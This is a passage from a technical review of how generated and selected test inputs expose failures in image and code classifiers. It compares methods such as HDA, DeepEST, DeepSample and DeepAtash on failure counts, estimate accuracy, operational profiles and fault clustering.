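Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make the pictures less valid or change more labels, and the overall numbers support this finding. People confirmed 271 of 715 reported failures (38%) with small steps and 33% with large steps, and the large steps produced more confirmed failures in total. The diffusion model on SVHN is a clear exception, with 15 of 66 failures confirmed for small steps and only 4 of 95 for large steps.

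### Why the search crosses the human boundary

The search stops when the classifier switches to another class. If the classifier switches before people do, they still see the seed's class in the picture and confirm the failure. If it switches after they do, its new answer is correct.

Suppose a path through latent space leads from a 5 at position 0 to a 6 at position 1. People see a 5 up to 0.5 and a 6 beyond it. The classifier switches from 5 to 6 only at 0.6, so its answers between 0.5 and 0.6 are wrong. The search counts them as correct, however, because they match the seed's label, 5. It continues until just beyond 0.6, where the classifier returns 6, and reports that correct answer as a failure.

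If a classifier switches too late about as often as too early, people should confirm the failure in about half of the valid pictures. On MNIST, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations kept 58% and 54% of labels, and Maryam and colleagues' VAE and GAN kept 49% and 63% with the larger steps. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. With the smaller steps, the VAE and GAN kept the label in seven of eight valid pictures, but that is too few pictures to draw a conclusion. Large steps can reduce the share further, because a search that jumps from 0.35 to 0.7 crosses both the classifier's boundary and people's at once. This may have happened with the diffusion model on SVHN.

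Late switches, where a network keeps its original answer after people see a different class, are a weakness of neural networks. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, caused them with small changes to the picture, even in some networks proven to keep their answers under such changes. They also found that defences against the usual attacks, which change the network's answer but not the picture's class, make late switches worse. A test that assumes the changed picture keeps the seed's label would count these errors as correct answers and make such a network look better than it is.

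As a classifier improves, its boundary should move closer to the human one, and fewer of the pictures just beyond it should be real failures. Riccio and Tonella checked this in their 2020 study of DeepJanus, using a better and a worse MNIST classifier. People failed to recognise the seed's digit in 21 of the better classifier's 90 misclassified pictures, and in 8 of the worse one's. When they did recognise the digit, their average confidence was 0.46 for the better classifier's pictures and 1.52 for the worse one's, on a scale from −2 to 2.

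They found the same pattern for a simulated car, where a road counts as valid if its bends satisfy an American design guideline. Of the roads just beyond the better driving system's limit, 1 of 142 was valid, compared with 56 of 229 for the worse system. This result is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on people judging validity by eye.

So a low rate of confirmed failures can reflect a good classifier, not only a poor generator. Riccio and Tonella showed people pairs of digits, one from the boundary of a better classifier and one from the boundary of a worse one. Both assessors picked the worse classifier's digit as easier to read 77 times and the better classifier's 4 times. A tester can therefore use boundary pictures to compare two networks even when many of the pictures are not failures.

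*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people differ in what they see, collected much more human data on such pictures. It used a diffusion model to make digits that either got similar probabilities for two classes from one network or were confidently put in different classes by two networks. After excluding careless participants, the study had about 117,000 answers from 246 people on 19,943 pictures. For close to 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers named one or both of the target digits. People disagreed noticeably about more than half of the pictures.

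How often people disagreed depended heavily on the pair of digits. Pictures between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9 split people's answers between the two target digits more than 35% of the time, while pictures between 1 and 8 or between 7 and 8 did so less than 3% of the time. A search for the classifier's boundary between 4 and 9 is therefore much more likely to end at a picture that people can't agree on than a search for its boundary between 1 and 8.

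The network's own scores are a poor guide to which pictures people disagree about. For one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08. After Wei and colleagues trained it further on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74 on pictures not used in that training. A tester with enough human ratings could perhaps train a similar network to sort new pictures before anyone looks at them. However, Wei and colleagues first removed pictures that didn't look like digits, and participants had to name a digit for every remaining picture.

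Pictures on which assessors disagree are worth keeping, because some systems include a monitor that is supposed to flag uncertain inputs, and developers need ambiguous pictures to test it. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) found too few in MNIST's test set for this, and argues that most test generators seldom make such pictures because they assume that the label stays fixed. Wei's results suggest that a search for the classifier's boundary can produce plenty.

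### Edits that don't aim for the boundary

Generators that make ordinary edits, without searching for the decision boundary, seem to produce images that still match their original labels far more often. In *DILLEMA* (2025), a language model proposes changes to an image's description, and a diffusion model edits the image to match. In a random sample of 300 edited images, people found only one that no longer matched its original label.

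That sample came from all the edited pictures, while Riccio and Tonella's assessors saw only misclassified ones. Edits that change the true class make up a larger share of the reported failures than of all edits. Suppose that 1 edit in 300 changes the class, and that the classifier gets all of those right but misclassifies 1% of the other pictures. Out of 10,000 edits, about 33 change the class and about 100 are misclassified. The tool reports all 133 as failures, so about a quarter of its "failures" are correct answers, even though 99.7% of the edits kept their label. To learn how many reported failures are real, a tester has to sample from the reported failures.

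### Why a better generator helps with photographs and not with digits

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the diffusion model produced the most confirmed failures. The VAE often failed before the search began. When it encoded and decoded 100 real pictures of teddy bears, the classifier recognised only 14 of the results. The GAN had no such difficulty with ImageNet, but its pictures lost their label more often than the diffusion model's. On CIFAR-10, people confirmed 37 of the diffusion model's failures and 5 of the GAN's. (Maryam and colleagues write that the advantage was up to 32 times, but their table gives about seven.)

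On the digits, the order was reversed. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which learned from colour photographs, and Maryam and colleagues gave it only five passes through each digit dataset. They suggest that small, plain pictures don't offer enough variety for the diffusion process to exploit. Another likely reason is that a photograph contains more that can change. A generator can alter the table, the lighting or the toppings until the classifier stops returning "pizza", and people will still see a pizza. A white digit on a black background has little to change except its shape, and changing that can turn it into a different digit.

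Maryam and colleagues' classifiers also differed in accuracy, with 99.5% on MNIST and 75% on ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier probably makes more mistakes on clear pictures, so a search can find real failures before it reaches ambiguous pictures. Some of the high rate for pizzas may therefore be due to the classifier, so it is safer to compare generators within one task than across tasks.

The diffusion results are harder to interpret because Maryam and colleagues lowered Stable Diffusion's guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows the prompt, from 3.5 for the seeds to 1.4 during the search. They write that this choice helps pictures keep to their label, but also that a lower value loosens the connection to the prompt. A picture could therefore drift away from the requested class even if its latent vector hardly moved. They don't report how many seeds changed class just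 from lowering the guidance, so it's unclear how many lost labels this explains.

The diffusion model is the better generator, but it is much slower. Based on the reported generation times, it needed roughly 26 minutes of computation for each confirmed failure on CIFAR-10, while the GAN needed about 15 seconds. But people had to look at about 14 of the GAN's pictures to find one real failure, compared with two or three of the diffusion model's. The diffusion model is therefore the better choice if assessors are scarcer than computing time.

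### How much two assessors can settle

Two assessors can agree by chance. If a share $p$ of all people would call a picture a 5 and the rest would call it a 6, two random assessors both say 5 with probability $p^2$. For an ambiguous picture with $p = 0.5$, this happens a quarter of the time, and the picture then counts as a confirmed failure. If the tester asked ten people and required at least eight to say 5, it would happen about 5% of the time. Even the low confirmation rates for digits may therefore be slightly too high.

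The form of the question can also affect people's answers. In Riccio and Tonella's ImageNet survey, the four options included "pizza" and the classifier's answer, which could prompt someone to see a pizza in a doubtful picture. In their study of HyNeA, Weissl and colleagues let assessors say they were unsure and treated this as a sign of ambiguity. They also argue that a cartoon-like picture may not be a valid test even if everyone recognises what it shows, a stricter standard of validity than Riccio and Tonella's.

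The studies are narrow in scope. Riccio and Tonella used only one class per dataset, and a 5 may be easier or harder to alter beyond recognition than a 0. Maryam and colleagues used only two ImageNet classes, both easy to recognise. Their digits and CIFAR-10 pictures were at most 32 pixels wide, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the low resolution.

Crowd workers may not be able to judge specialised pictures. In the study of power equipment, Ghobari and colleagues gave two labellers about three hours of training and discarded the roughly 13% of pictures on which they disagreed. The labellers could spot distorted pictures, but they couldn't tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked after the diffusion model had added snow. The company's experts had to check every picture the labellers had passed.

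## Weighting tests by how often such inputs occur in use

People can check only a limited number of generated pictures, so a tester wants to choose inputs that occur often and that the classifier probably gets wrong. An input $x$ adds $Q(x)f(x)$ to the failure probability in use, so it matters only if both factors are above zero. The tester knows neither in advance, but can estimate $Q$ from data and guess at $f$ from the classifier's own scores. The tester can then use these two numbers to rank possible tests and take the best, or draw tests at random, with higher probabilities for the suspicious ones, and afterwards correct the estimated failure probability for the uneven sampling.

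### Ranking seeds by density and fragility

*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents HDA, a method that slightly alters the pixels of real test pictures. It ranks these pictures, or seeds, to choose which to alter, and uses a VAE only for that choice.

CIT4DNN assumes that latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, whereas HDA looks at where the training pictures actually lie. The encoder turns training picture $i$ into a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and spread $h_i$, and HDA averages the $n$ curves:

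$$p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_{h_i}(z-\mu_i).$$

Suppose three training pictures lie at 0, 0.2 and 3 on a single latent coordinate, each with a spread of 0.5. The density is about 0.52 at 0.1, between the first two pictures, and about 0.27 at 3, where there is only one picture.

The density is only as informative as the latent space. Huang and colleagues grouped the latent vectors into clusters and scored how well these matched the true classes, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The VAE scored 0.57 on MNIST, 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.01 on SVHN. On SVHN, neighbouring vectors are therefore almost no help in identifying which digit a picture shows, and a dense region may simply contain house numbers with common colours.

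A seed is fragile if the classifier gets a large share of the slightly altered versions of it wrong. Measuring that share would use up the testing budget, so HDA predicts it from the seed alone. One measure of fragility is the largest rate at which any single pixel changes $J(x)$, the score gap that Maryam and colleagues used, with its sign reversed so that it is positive when the classifier is wrong. It requires access to the network's internals. The other needs only the classifier's scores $\sigma_i$. For a seed of class $y$, it is

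$$S_{\text{sep}}(x) = \min_{\hat x:\ \hat y \neq y}\ \max_i\ |\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(\hat x)|.$$

The separation measure finds the picture $\hat x$ from another class whose scores are most like the seed's, and returns the largest difference between the two sets of scores. Suppose the seed is a doubtful 4 that scores 0.60 for "4" and 0.35 for "9", and the closest match is a real 9 that scores 0.45 and 0.50. The separation is then 0.15. A small separation means the seed is fragile. On five datasets, the correlation between this measure and a direct estimate of fragility ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

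HDA puts density and fragility on the same scale, multiplies them and selects the seeds with the highest products. A very common but robust image might score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a rare but very fragile one 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A moderately common and moderately fragile image would score higher than both, at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

The selected seeds had between 3.5 and 12 times the latent density of random test pictures. DeepGini, which prefers pictures with similar scores for every class, selected seeds with about half the density of random ones on MNIST and a seventh on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. This is direct evidence that the two aims conflict, since a tester who follows only the classifier's uncertainty drifts towards unusual inputs. Surprisingly, DeepGini's seeds were also no more fragile than random ones, although a small change should be enough to alter the predicted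 class when the scores are nearly tied.

Ranking gives seeds outside the top of the list no chance of selection, so importance weights cannot turn the results into an estimate of $\theta$. The selected seeds also tend to cluster. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, they all come from the highest peak of the density.

### Searching the pixels

From each seed $x$, HDA searches for an altered picture $x'$ that solves

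$$\max_{x'}\ J(x') + \alpha L(x,x') \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \max_j |x_j - x'_j| \le r.$$

$L$ rewards similarity to the seed, usually measured by the average squared pixel difference, and $\alpha$ sets how much similarity counts. The limit $r$ is based on the observation that pictures of different classes in a dataset are always at least some minimum distance apart, so staying within half that distance should keep the seed's label correct. For MNIST, $r$ is 0.1, so a pixel with value 0.5 can only change to a value between 0.4 and 0.6.

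The goals of misclassification and similarity to the seed compete, because the most similar picture is the seed itself, which the classifier labels correctly. HDA's genetic algorithm therefore leaves out the similarity term until the classifier mislabels most of its 1,000 candidates. It then adds the term, and drops it again if the classifier labels too many candidates correctly. An ordinary genetic algorithm with a high $\alpha$ ended up with no misclassified pictures, while this version kept about 60% misclassified.

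The choice of seeds strongly affects the success rate. On MNIST, the pixel search succeeded for 21% of random seeds and 68% of the seeds HDA chose. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, succeeded for 79% of the same seeds and took a fraction of a second, while HDA took minutes. However, HDA needs only the classifier's scores and makes fainter changes.

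Huang and colleagues also compared HDA with Dola's validator-guided search and with random sampling from a VAE's latent space. HDA changed MNIST images by about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.92 for Dola's search and 0.56 for latent sampling. The last two averages are far above $r$, so the seed's label may no longer apply to those images. One of the latent samples that started as a 7 looks like a 1. Dola's search may have been at a disadvantage because it got 10 steps per seed here, compared with up to 30 in the original study.

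### Retraining on HDA's failures

To see whether the failures were useful, Huang and colleagues retrained networks on 5,000 tests from each method. They measured accuracy on ordinary test pictures and on a new set of slightly altered pictures, every one of which the original networks had misclassified.

| Tests added to training | MNIST, altered | MNIST, ordinary | SVHN, altered | SVHN, ordinary |
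|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 98.7% | 0% | 94.9% |
| HDA | 96.7% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| PGD | 84.1% | 97.1% | 72.9% | 81.4% |
| Neuron coverage | 48.9% | 98.8% | 38.6% | 85.7% |
| Dola's search | 45.7% | 97.9% | 16.2% | 80.2% |
| Random latent vectors | 47.3% | 97.4% | 20.6% | 82.3% |

HDA is well ahead on the altered pictures, but these seem to come from the same kind of pixel search as its training examples, which gives it an advantage.

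The SVHN results are more worrying, because retraining on HDA's failures raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 5.1% to 11.3%, and to 19.4% with 50,000 added tests. If the ordinary test pictures are representative of use, retraining more than doubled $\theta$. HDA did less damage on SVHN than the other methods, but a developer who cares about performance in use would have done best not to retrain this network.

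This is probably because HDA weights the seeds, but not the alterations, by how often such pictures occur. Huang and colleagues estimated the share of each seed's neighbourhood that the classifier gets wrong. Around HDA's fragile SVHN seeds, it was typically about 1 picture in 4,000, if the published logarithms are natural ones. Around random seeds, it was practically zero. A search can find a bad alteration of a very common picture even though the alteration itself is improbable. HDA therefore suits a tester who is worried about attackers or wants the network to withstand faint noise, but it is much less informative about everyday failures than the phrase "distribution-aware" suggests.

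### Sampling suspicious inputs and correcting the estimate

In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) keep the sampling random. Their method, DeepEST, starts from the operational dataset, a large collection of unlabelled inputs from use. It chooses which of these pictures people should label and creates no new ones.

DeepEST needs a sign that an input may fail. This can be low confidence, meaning a low top score, or internal values unlike those for the training data. One version combines the two kinds of sign. At each step, the program draws input $i$ with probability

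$$q_i = 0.8\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_h w_h} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{N-m},$$

where $w_i$ is the input's weight, which is zero for unsuspicious inputs, $N$ is the size of the dataset and $m$ is the number of inputs drawn so far. So 80% of the draws favour suspicious inputs, and the other 20% can land anywhere. Guerriero and colleagues call the sampling adaptive, although the published weights depend on which inputs the program has drawn and not on whether they failed.

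After each draw, the program estimates the failure probability as

$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(F + \frac{f(x_i)}{q_i}\right),$$

where $F$ is the number of failures it had already found. The second term estimates how many remain. The final estimate is the average over all steps.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 inputs, 200 of them are equally suspicious, and people will label 200. Each suspicious input has a probability of about 0.004 of being selected at each step, so a failure on one counts as roughly 250 failures. After dividing by 10,000 and averaging over the 200 steps, that failure adds about 0.01 percentage points to the estimate. Each unsuspicious input has a probability of 0.00002, so a failure on one counts as 50,000 failures and adds 2.5 percentage points.

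If 10 of the unsuspicious inputs are confident errors, their true contribution to $\theta$ is 0.1 points. DeepEST has about a 4% chance of drawing one of them, so it will usually estimate their contribution as zero, and about once in 25 runs as 2.5 points. The average is right, but a developer runs the test only once. The 20% of unguided draws give DeepEST some chance of finding confident errors, which a pure boundary search misses, but they occasionally make the estimate far too high.

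### Failures found and accuracy of the estimate

Guerriero and colleagues compared DeepEST with simple random sampling on five networks, with 200 labels per run and 30 runs each. In the table, a relative error below 1 means DeepEST had a lower squared error than random sampling.

| Network and dataset | Failures, random | Failures, confidence | Failures, combined | Relative error, confidence | Relative error, combined |
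|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

DeepEST found the most failures on every network when guided by confidence. On the two MNIST networks, it found almost half of the dataset's failures by labeling only 200 of its 10,000 inputs. But its estimates were worse than random sampling's on every network. The combined version found fewer failures but gave much better estimates on three networks. I count the other two as level because, with only 30 runs, ratios between about a half and two could easily be due to chance.

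A small random sample can miss every failure, and this weakness of random sampling doesn't show up in its average error. In some of the smaller tests on the first MNIST network, 18 of 30 samples contained no failures, so the estimated accuracy was 100% and most testers would think the network was perfect. This is about what one would expect from 50 labels, since the chance that a network with 99.05% accuracy gets all 50 right is $0.9905^{50}$, or 62%.

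### Why extra failures can come free

A simpler method in *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) draws each input with a probability proportional to its guessed failure probability, which can be one minus the classifier's confidence. It then divides each failure by the probability of drawing that input.

For independent draws with probabilities $V$, the variance of the estimate from $n$ tests is

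$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{Q(x)^2 f(x)}{V(x)} - \theta^2\right).$$

Under proportional testing, $V = Q$ and the sum is $\theta$. Now suppose that inputs with a guessed failure probability $g$ fail a share $g$ of the time, and set $V = Qg/\theta$. The $g$ cancels within each group of inputs, and the sum is again $\theta$. The two estimates are equally precise, but the second sample contains many more failures. The variance is smallest when $V$ is proportional to $Q\sqrt{g}$, a compromise between the two.

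For the earlier classifier with three regions, 1,000 tests would give these results:

| Tests drawn in proportion to | Typical region | Near the boundary | Rare, confidently wrong | Expected failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | 940 | 50 | 10 | 18 | 0.42 points |
| $Q\sqrt{g}$ | 705 | 237 | 58 | 68 | 0.29 points |
| $Qg$ | 266 | 565 | 169 | 165 | 0.42 points |

A tester can therefore find nine times as many failures with no loss of precision, or four times as many with a better estimate. These gains depend on $g$ being accurate. If $g$ comes from confidence scores, the rare region looks as safe as the typical one. Drawing tests in proportion to $Qg$ then puts only about 3 in the rare region, with one expected failure among them, and the standard error rises to 0.48 points. The loss of precision is modest here, but it would be much larger for a network that gives its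 mistakes scores of 0.9999.

The results in DeepSample are broadly similar. With 200 labels and guided by confidence, this method found 70 failures on MNIST, where random sampling found 15, and 144 on CIFAR-100, where random sampling found 78. Its estimates were about as good as random sampling's in most settings but clearly worse on CIFAR-100, where the earlier study had found many errors at high confidence. DeepEST's estimates were among the worst, and Guerriero and colleagues now recommend the simpler method to testers who want both failures and an estimate.

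### A replication on models of code

Most of this evidence comes from small image datasets. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated the comparison on 17 language models that classify program code. The table gives their results for two tasks: recognising when two pieces of code do the same thing, and finding code with maintenance problems. Both again use 200 labels, with confidence as the guide. Errors are in percentage points.

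| Method | Same function: error | Failures | Maintenance: error | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.5 | 41 | 3.4 | 80 |
| DeepEST | 5.6 | 76 | 8.2 | 102 |
| Proportional to guessed risk | 2.6 | 44 | 3.2 | 89 |
| Groups across the range of risk | 1.9 | 42 | 2.8 | 80 |

Since the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, DeepEST's 200 labels gave an estimate about as good as one from 35 to 40 randomly chosen inputs. DeepEST's advantage in finding failures was also smaller than on MNIST. These models were often wrong, and a method for finding rare failures helps less when failures are common.

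The most accurate estimates came from a method that groups inputs by guessed risk and samples at random from every group. This is a form of distribution coverage that spreads tests evenly over levels of risk instead of latent features. It finds no more failures than random sampling. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), a study of 15 selection methods on 13 networks, similarly recommends diversity-based methods for accurate estimates.

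### When use differs from the training data

All these weights are based on some dataset, and the estimate holds only if the inputs seen in use resemble it. Huang and colleagues state that HDA assumes future inputs follow the training distribution. Guerriero and colleagues intend their operational dataset to come from use, but in their 2021 experiments they used the standard test set, which comes from the same source as the training data.

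The DeepEST paper argues that a representative sample of old inputs contains few failures, so testers risk overestimating accuracy when conditions drift, and that actively looking for failures reduces this risk. The paper is right about the risk, but DeepEST's weights are meant to recover the failure rate on the old inputs. If they work, DeepEST's estimate will be just as out of date as one from a representative sample. The tester does find more failures, which may turn out to be common under the new conditions.

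A generative model trained on the classifier's training data has the same gaps as that data, and its density estimates may not reveal them. If the data contains no white trailers, for example, an encoder still maps an image of one to a latent vector, and that vector may not fall in a sparse region of the latent space.

One remedy is to use a generator trained on other data. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* applies large, pre-trained diffusion models to images from the Udacity driving simulator, to test a driving network in conditions the simulator doesn't offer. It compares three methods. InstructPix2Pix edits the image according to a written instruction. Stable Diffusion repaints selected parts of it. ControlNet also repaints, but follows the edges in the original image, which should help keep the road in place.

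The study covers 52 new conditions in six categories and excludes those that would call for a different driving action. This gives it a better oracle than most image tests have. The simulator still provides the road's position, so the tester can tell when the car leaves the road without needing people to agree on what the image shows. The oracle fails only if the diffusion model has moved or hidden the road, so the segmentation check on each image matters. The 3% of images that the check wrongly accepts could each cause a false alarm. A drive of several hundred images would include several of them, although a single bad image may not push the car off the road.

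For each condition, the study generated 2,000 images per method and measured how poorly a VAE reconstructed them. It then classed the conditions as familiar, intermediate or unfamiliar. Unlike Dola's validator, it keeps the unfamiliar ones as tests. These classes reflect how far a condition lies from the training images, but not how often it occurs in use. Snow, for example, may be classed as unfamiliar even if it falls for four months of the year where the car will drive.

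The VAE error may not show where the network will fail, either. In DeepSample, the same kind of error was almost useless for finding bad steering on Udacity images. For one network, a sample guided by it contained 18 large steering errors, the same as a random sample, while one guided by the network's own internal values contained 33. Those were ordinary images from a single dataset. Sunshine and snow differ much more, so the VAE error could be more informative when the weather changes. A tester should still drive in the familiar conditions too.

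### Testing for features seen in operation

*Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) presents DeepAtash, a tool that generates failures with features the tester specifies. Like DeepHyperion-CS, it places every input on a map whose axes are human-defined features. If operators notice that a system in use receives inputs from a part of the map that the training data hardly covered, the tester can give DeepAtash the corresponding feature ranges. Its search then favours inputs that are close to those ranges, close to failure and different from one another.

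People also build the representation that DeepAtash edits, so the tool doesn't have the gaps of a generative model. It is still limited by its designers' choices and can't target a feature that nobody thought to measure.

For a driving system, each test is a full simulated drive, so simulating thousands of roads during a search would take too long. DeepAtash-LR adds a surrogate model that quickly predicts the outcome of a simulation, so the search can skip roads that seem unlikely to cause a failure. In Zohdinasab's experiments, the surrogate was essential for finding failures within the chosen ranges. However, if the surrogate wrongly predicts that a dangerous road is safe, the search may never simulate that road.

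Zohdinasab also retrained the systems on the generated inputs. The systems improved on the targeted features and did not get worse elsewhere, unlike the SVHN network that Huang and colleagues retrained on HDA's failures. This is plausibly because DeepAtash adds whole inputs of a kind that occur in use, while HDA adds familiar pictures with crafted noise.

DeepAtash uses the operational profile to target its search for failures, but like any such search, it doesn't measure a failure rate. To measure that rate, the tester has to draw ordinary inputs at random from the same ranges.

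### Where the profile comes from and what an error costs

Before deployment, there may be no operational data. For some features, testers can use outside records, such as weather statistics for how often it snows in a region or traffic counts for how many lorries use a road. A trial run can supply unlabelled inputs for a method like DeepEST, but only from the places and seasons it covers. For many features, such as how people will hold a phone when they photograph a document, developers may be able to do little more than guess.

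The effect of a wrong profile is easy to calculate. Divide the inputs into kinds, let $Q_k$ be the true share of kind $k$ and $\hat Q_k$ the assumed share, and let $\theta_k$ be the failure rate for that kind. If the tester has measured the failure rates correctly, the error in the estimate is

$$\hat\theta - \theta = \sum_k (\hat Q_k - Q_k)\,\theta_k.$$

Suppose a driving network fails on 1% of scenes in clear weather, 3% in rain and 20% in snow. If a tester assumes these conditions make up 80%, 15% and 5% of use, the estimated failure probability is 2.25%. If the true shares are 70%, 15% and 15%, the actual probability is 4.15%. The estimate is 1.9 percentage points too low because the tester assigned 10% of use to clear weather instead of snow, and the failure rates in those conditions differ by 19 points. If the network failed equally often in all weather, the same mistake would not affect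 the estimate, so a tester needs an accurate profile mainly for features that strongly affect the failure rate.

More tests would not correct the error from the assumed profile. A thousand tests allocated in proportion to that profile already bring the standard error down to about 0.47 points, a quarter of the error from the profile, and a hundred thousand would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

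The formula also assumes that the failure rate within each kind stays the same, which may not hold. DeepSample cites a study by Recht and colleagues in which networks' accuracy on new pictures fell below their published accuracy, by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet. If accuracy can fall that far on new pictures for the same task, it could easily fall further when a network moves to new roads or new users. A tester would then probably learn more from a few hundred labelled inputs from the new setting than from any reweighting of the old ones.

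## Whether generated failures lead to distinct faults

A developer with a thousand confirmed failures still has to work out how many separate faults caused them. If a classifier reads every 5 with a nearly closed lower loop as a 6, a search that starts from many different 5s may return hundreds of failures caused by that one fault. Another search might return only forty failures, but if each has a different cause, it gives the developers far more faults to repair.

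Researchers disagree about whether every failure results from a fault. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), Aghababaeyan and colleagues write that a wrong prediction implies a fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that it doesn't necessarily, because no classifier can be right about everything. The second view seems safer for generated images, since people can't classify many of them either. A group of similar failures on clear images is much better evidence of a specific defect than any single failure.

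### Ways to group failures

Suppose a tester has six failures. The classifier read three thick 5s and one thin 5 as 6, and two thick 3s as 8. Grouping the failures by true and predicted class gives groups of four and two, while grouping them by stroke thickness gives groups of five and one. If the classifier handles thick strokes badly in general, grouping by thickness is more accurate, because grouping by class splits one fault in two.

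Grouping failures by class pair requires only the expected label and the predicted label, and LATTE's count of conflicting predictions works the same way. Clustering doesn't require the tester to name a feature, but it assumes that images close together in some space fail for the same reason. Grouping by a shared, named feature gives developers a description they can act on, but it misses causes that people have no word for.

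Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults by clustering failures. They pass each failing picture through VGG-16, a network trained on photographs, which turns it into 512 numbers. They add the true and predicted classes, compress the result and run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. Each group counts as one fault. HDBSCAN leaves out isolated points, so the method can miss a rare fault that caused only one failure. For one CIFAR-10 network, 2,880 failures on the training and test pictures gave 187 faults. *CAFD* (2026) still estimates faults this way.

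To check that the clusters correspond to causes, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two CIFAR-10 networks separately for each of the ten largest clusters, using the original training data plus 85% of the cluster's failures. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of that cluster's remaining failures, compared with 28% and 30% of the failures in other clusters. This gap supports the grouping, but almost any grouping by similarity would produce a gap, because training on an image helps a network classify similar images. Retraining also changes some predictions regardless of what data is added, so the experiment needed a control retrained without the extra failures.

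The number of clusters depends heavily on the settings. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) applied the same procedure to the same type of MNIST network, LeNet-5. In the earlier study, the network misread 9,270 pictures, which formed 85 clusters. The network in *TEASMA* was more accurate and misread only about 2,400 training pictures, but these formed 307 clusters. The more accurate network surely doesn't have more faults. Cluster counts can therefore be used to compare two test sets for one network, as long as the clusters stay fixed, but not to compare two networks.

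### Coverage as a predictor of fault detection

TEASMA predicts what share of a network's faults a test set will detect before anyone labels the tests. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cluster the network's failures on its training data and define the fault detection rate of a test set $T$ as

$$\text{FDR}(T) = \frac{\text{clusters with at least one failure in } T}{\text{all clusters}}.$$

The rate is the fraction of clusters that a test set reaches, so a test set that reaches 150 of 300 clusters has a rate of 0.5, even if a thousand of its failures fall in the same cluster. To predict this rate, the method draws many subsets of the training data, computes the rate and a label-free score for each, and fits a curve that predicts the rate from the score. It then applies the curve to subsets of the test data.

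One of the scores is Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), the share of latent feature combinations that a test set covers. Another, distance-based surprise coverage, is based on surprise adequacy, a measure of how unusual the network's internal values are. The range of surprise adequacy is divided into 1,000 bins, and the score counts the bins that the tests reach. The third, the mutation score, uses copies of the network with small random changes, such as shuffled weights. It rises when the tests include pictures that the original network gets right and the altered copies get wrong.

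The table covers eight combinations of network and dataset, from MNIST to ImageNet. A ratio of 1.5 means that a test set with a predicted rate of 0.4 detected about 0.6 of the faults.

| Score | Average error | Range of errors | Actual rate divided by predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.09 | 0.05–0.12 | 0.95–1.23 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.17 | 0.06–0.26 | 0.81–1.67 |
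| IDC | 0.18 | 0.06–0.25 | 1.10–1.62 |

A fourth score, likelihood-based surprise coverage, did so badly that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The mutation score was clearly the best, but it took about eight times as long as IDC, and it requires access to the network's weights. IDC's error of 0.18 is large because a test set with a predicted rate of 0.6 could easily have a true rate of 0.42 or 0.78.

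IDC's predictions were too low on every network. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute this to IDC not taking the network into account. Images that the network classifies correctly raise coverage without detecting a fault, and the training data contain more of them than the test data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the MNIST network was 96% accurate on both datasets and its actual rates were still about 1.45 times the predicted ones. For the test data, they excluded clusters that contained no test failures, which raises the actual rate and probably explains part of the gap.

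The number of tests is a more serious problem. On the training subsets, the rank correlation between IDC and the fault detection rate was at least 0.99 for every network. But the subsets varied in size, and a larger subset covers more combinations and also reaches more clusters, so size alone could produce a correlation. Distance-based surprise coverage had the same near-perfect correlation, but when Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared subsets of equal size, its correlation with the number of faults ranged from −0.25 to 0.30 on four networks.

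Abbasishahkoo and colleagues don't report such a comparison for IDC, or how well test set size alone predicts fault detection. Their results therefore don't show that a test set with higher coverage detects more faults than another of the same size. They also used only real pictures, so their results provide little evidence about generated ones.

### Searching for failures and then clustering them

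A stricter way to check a grouping of failures is to start with known causes. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) mixes known numbers of failing images from several introduced scenarios, so one can compare the clusters with the true causes. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (2025), Speth, Jasper and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich introduced faults into classifiers and used a generator to look for them.

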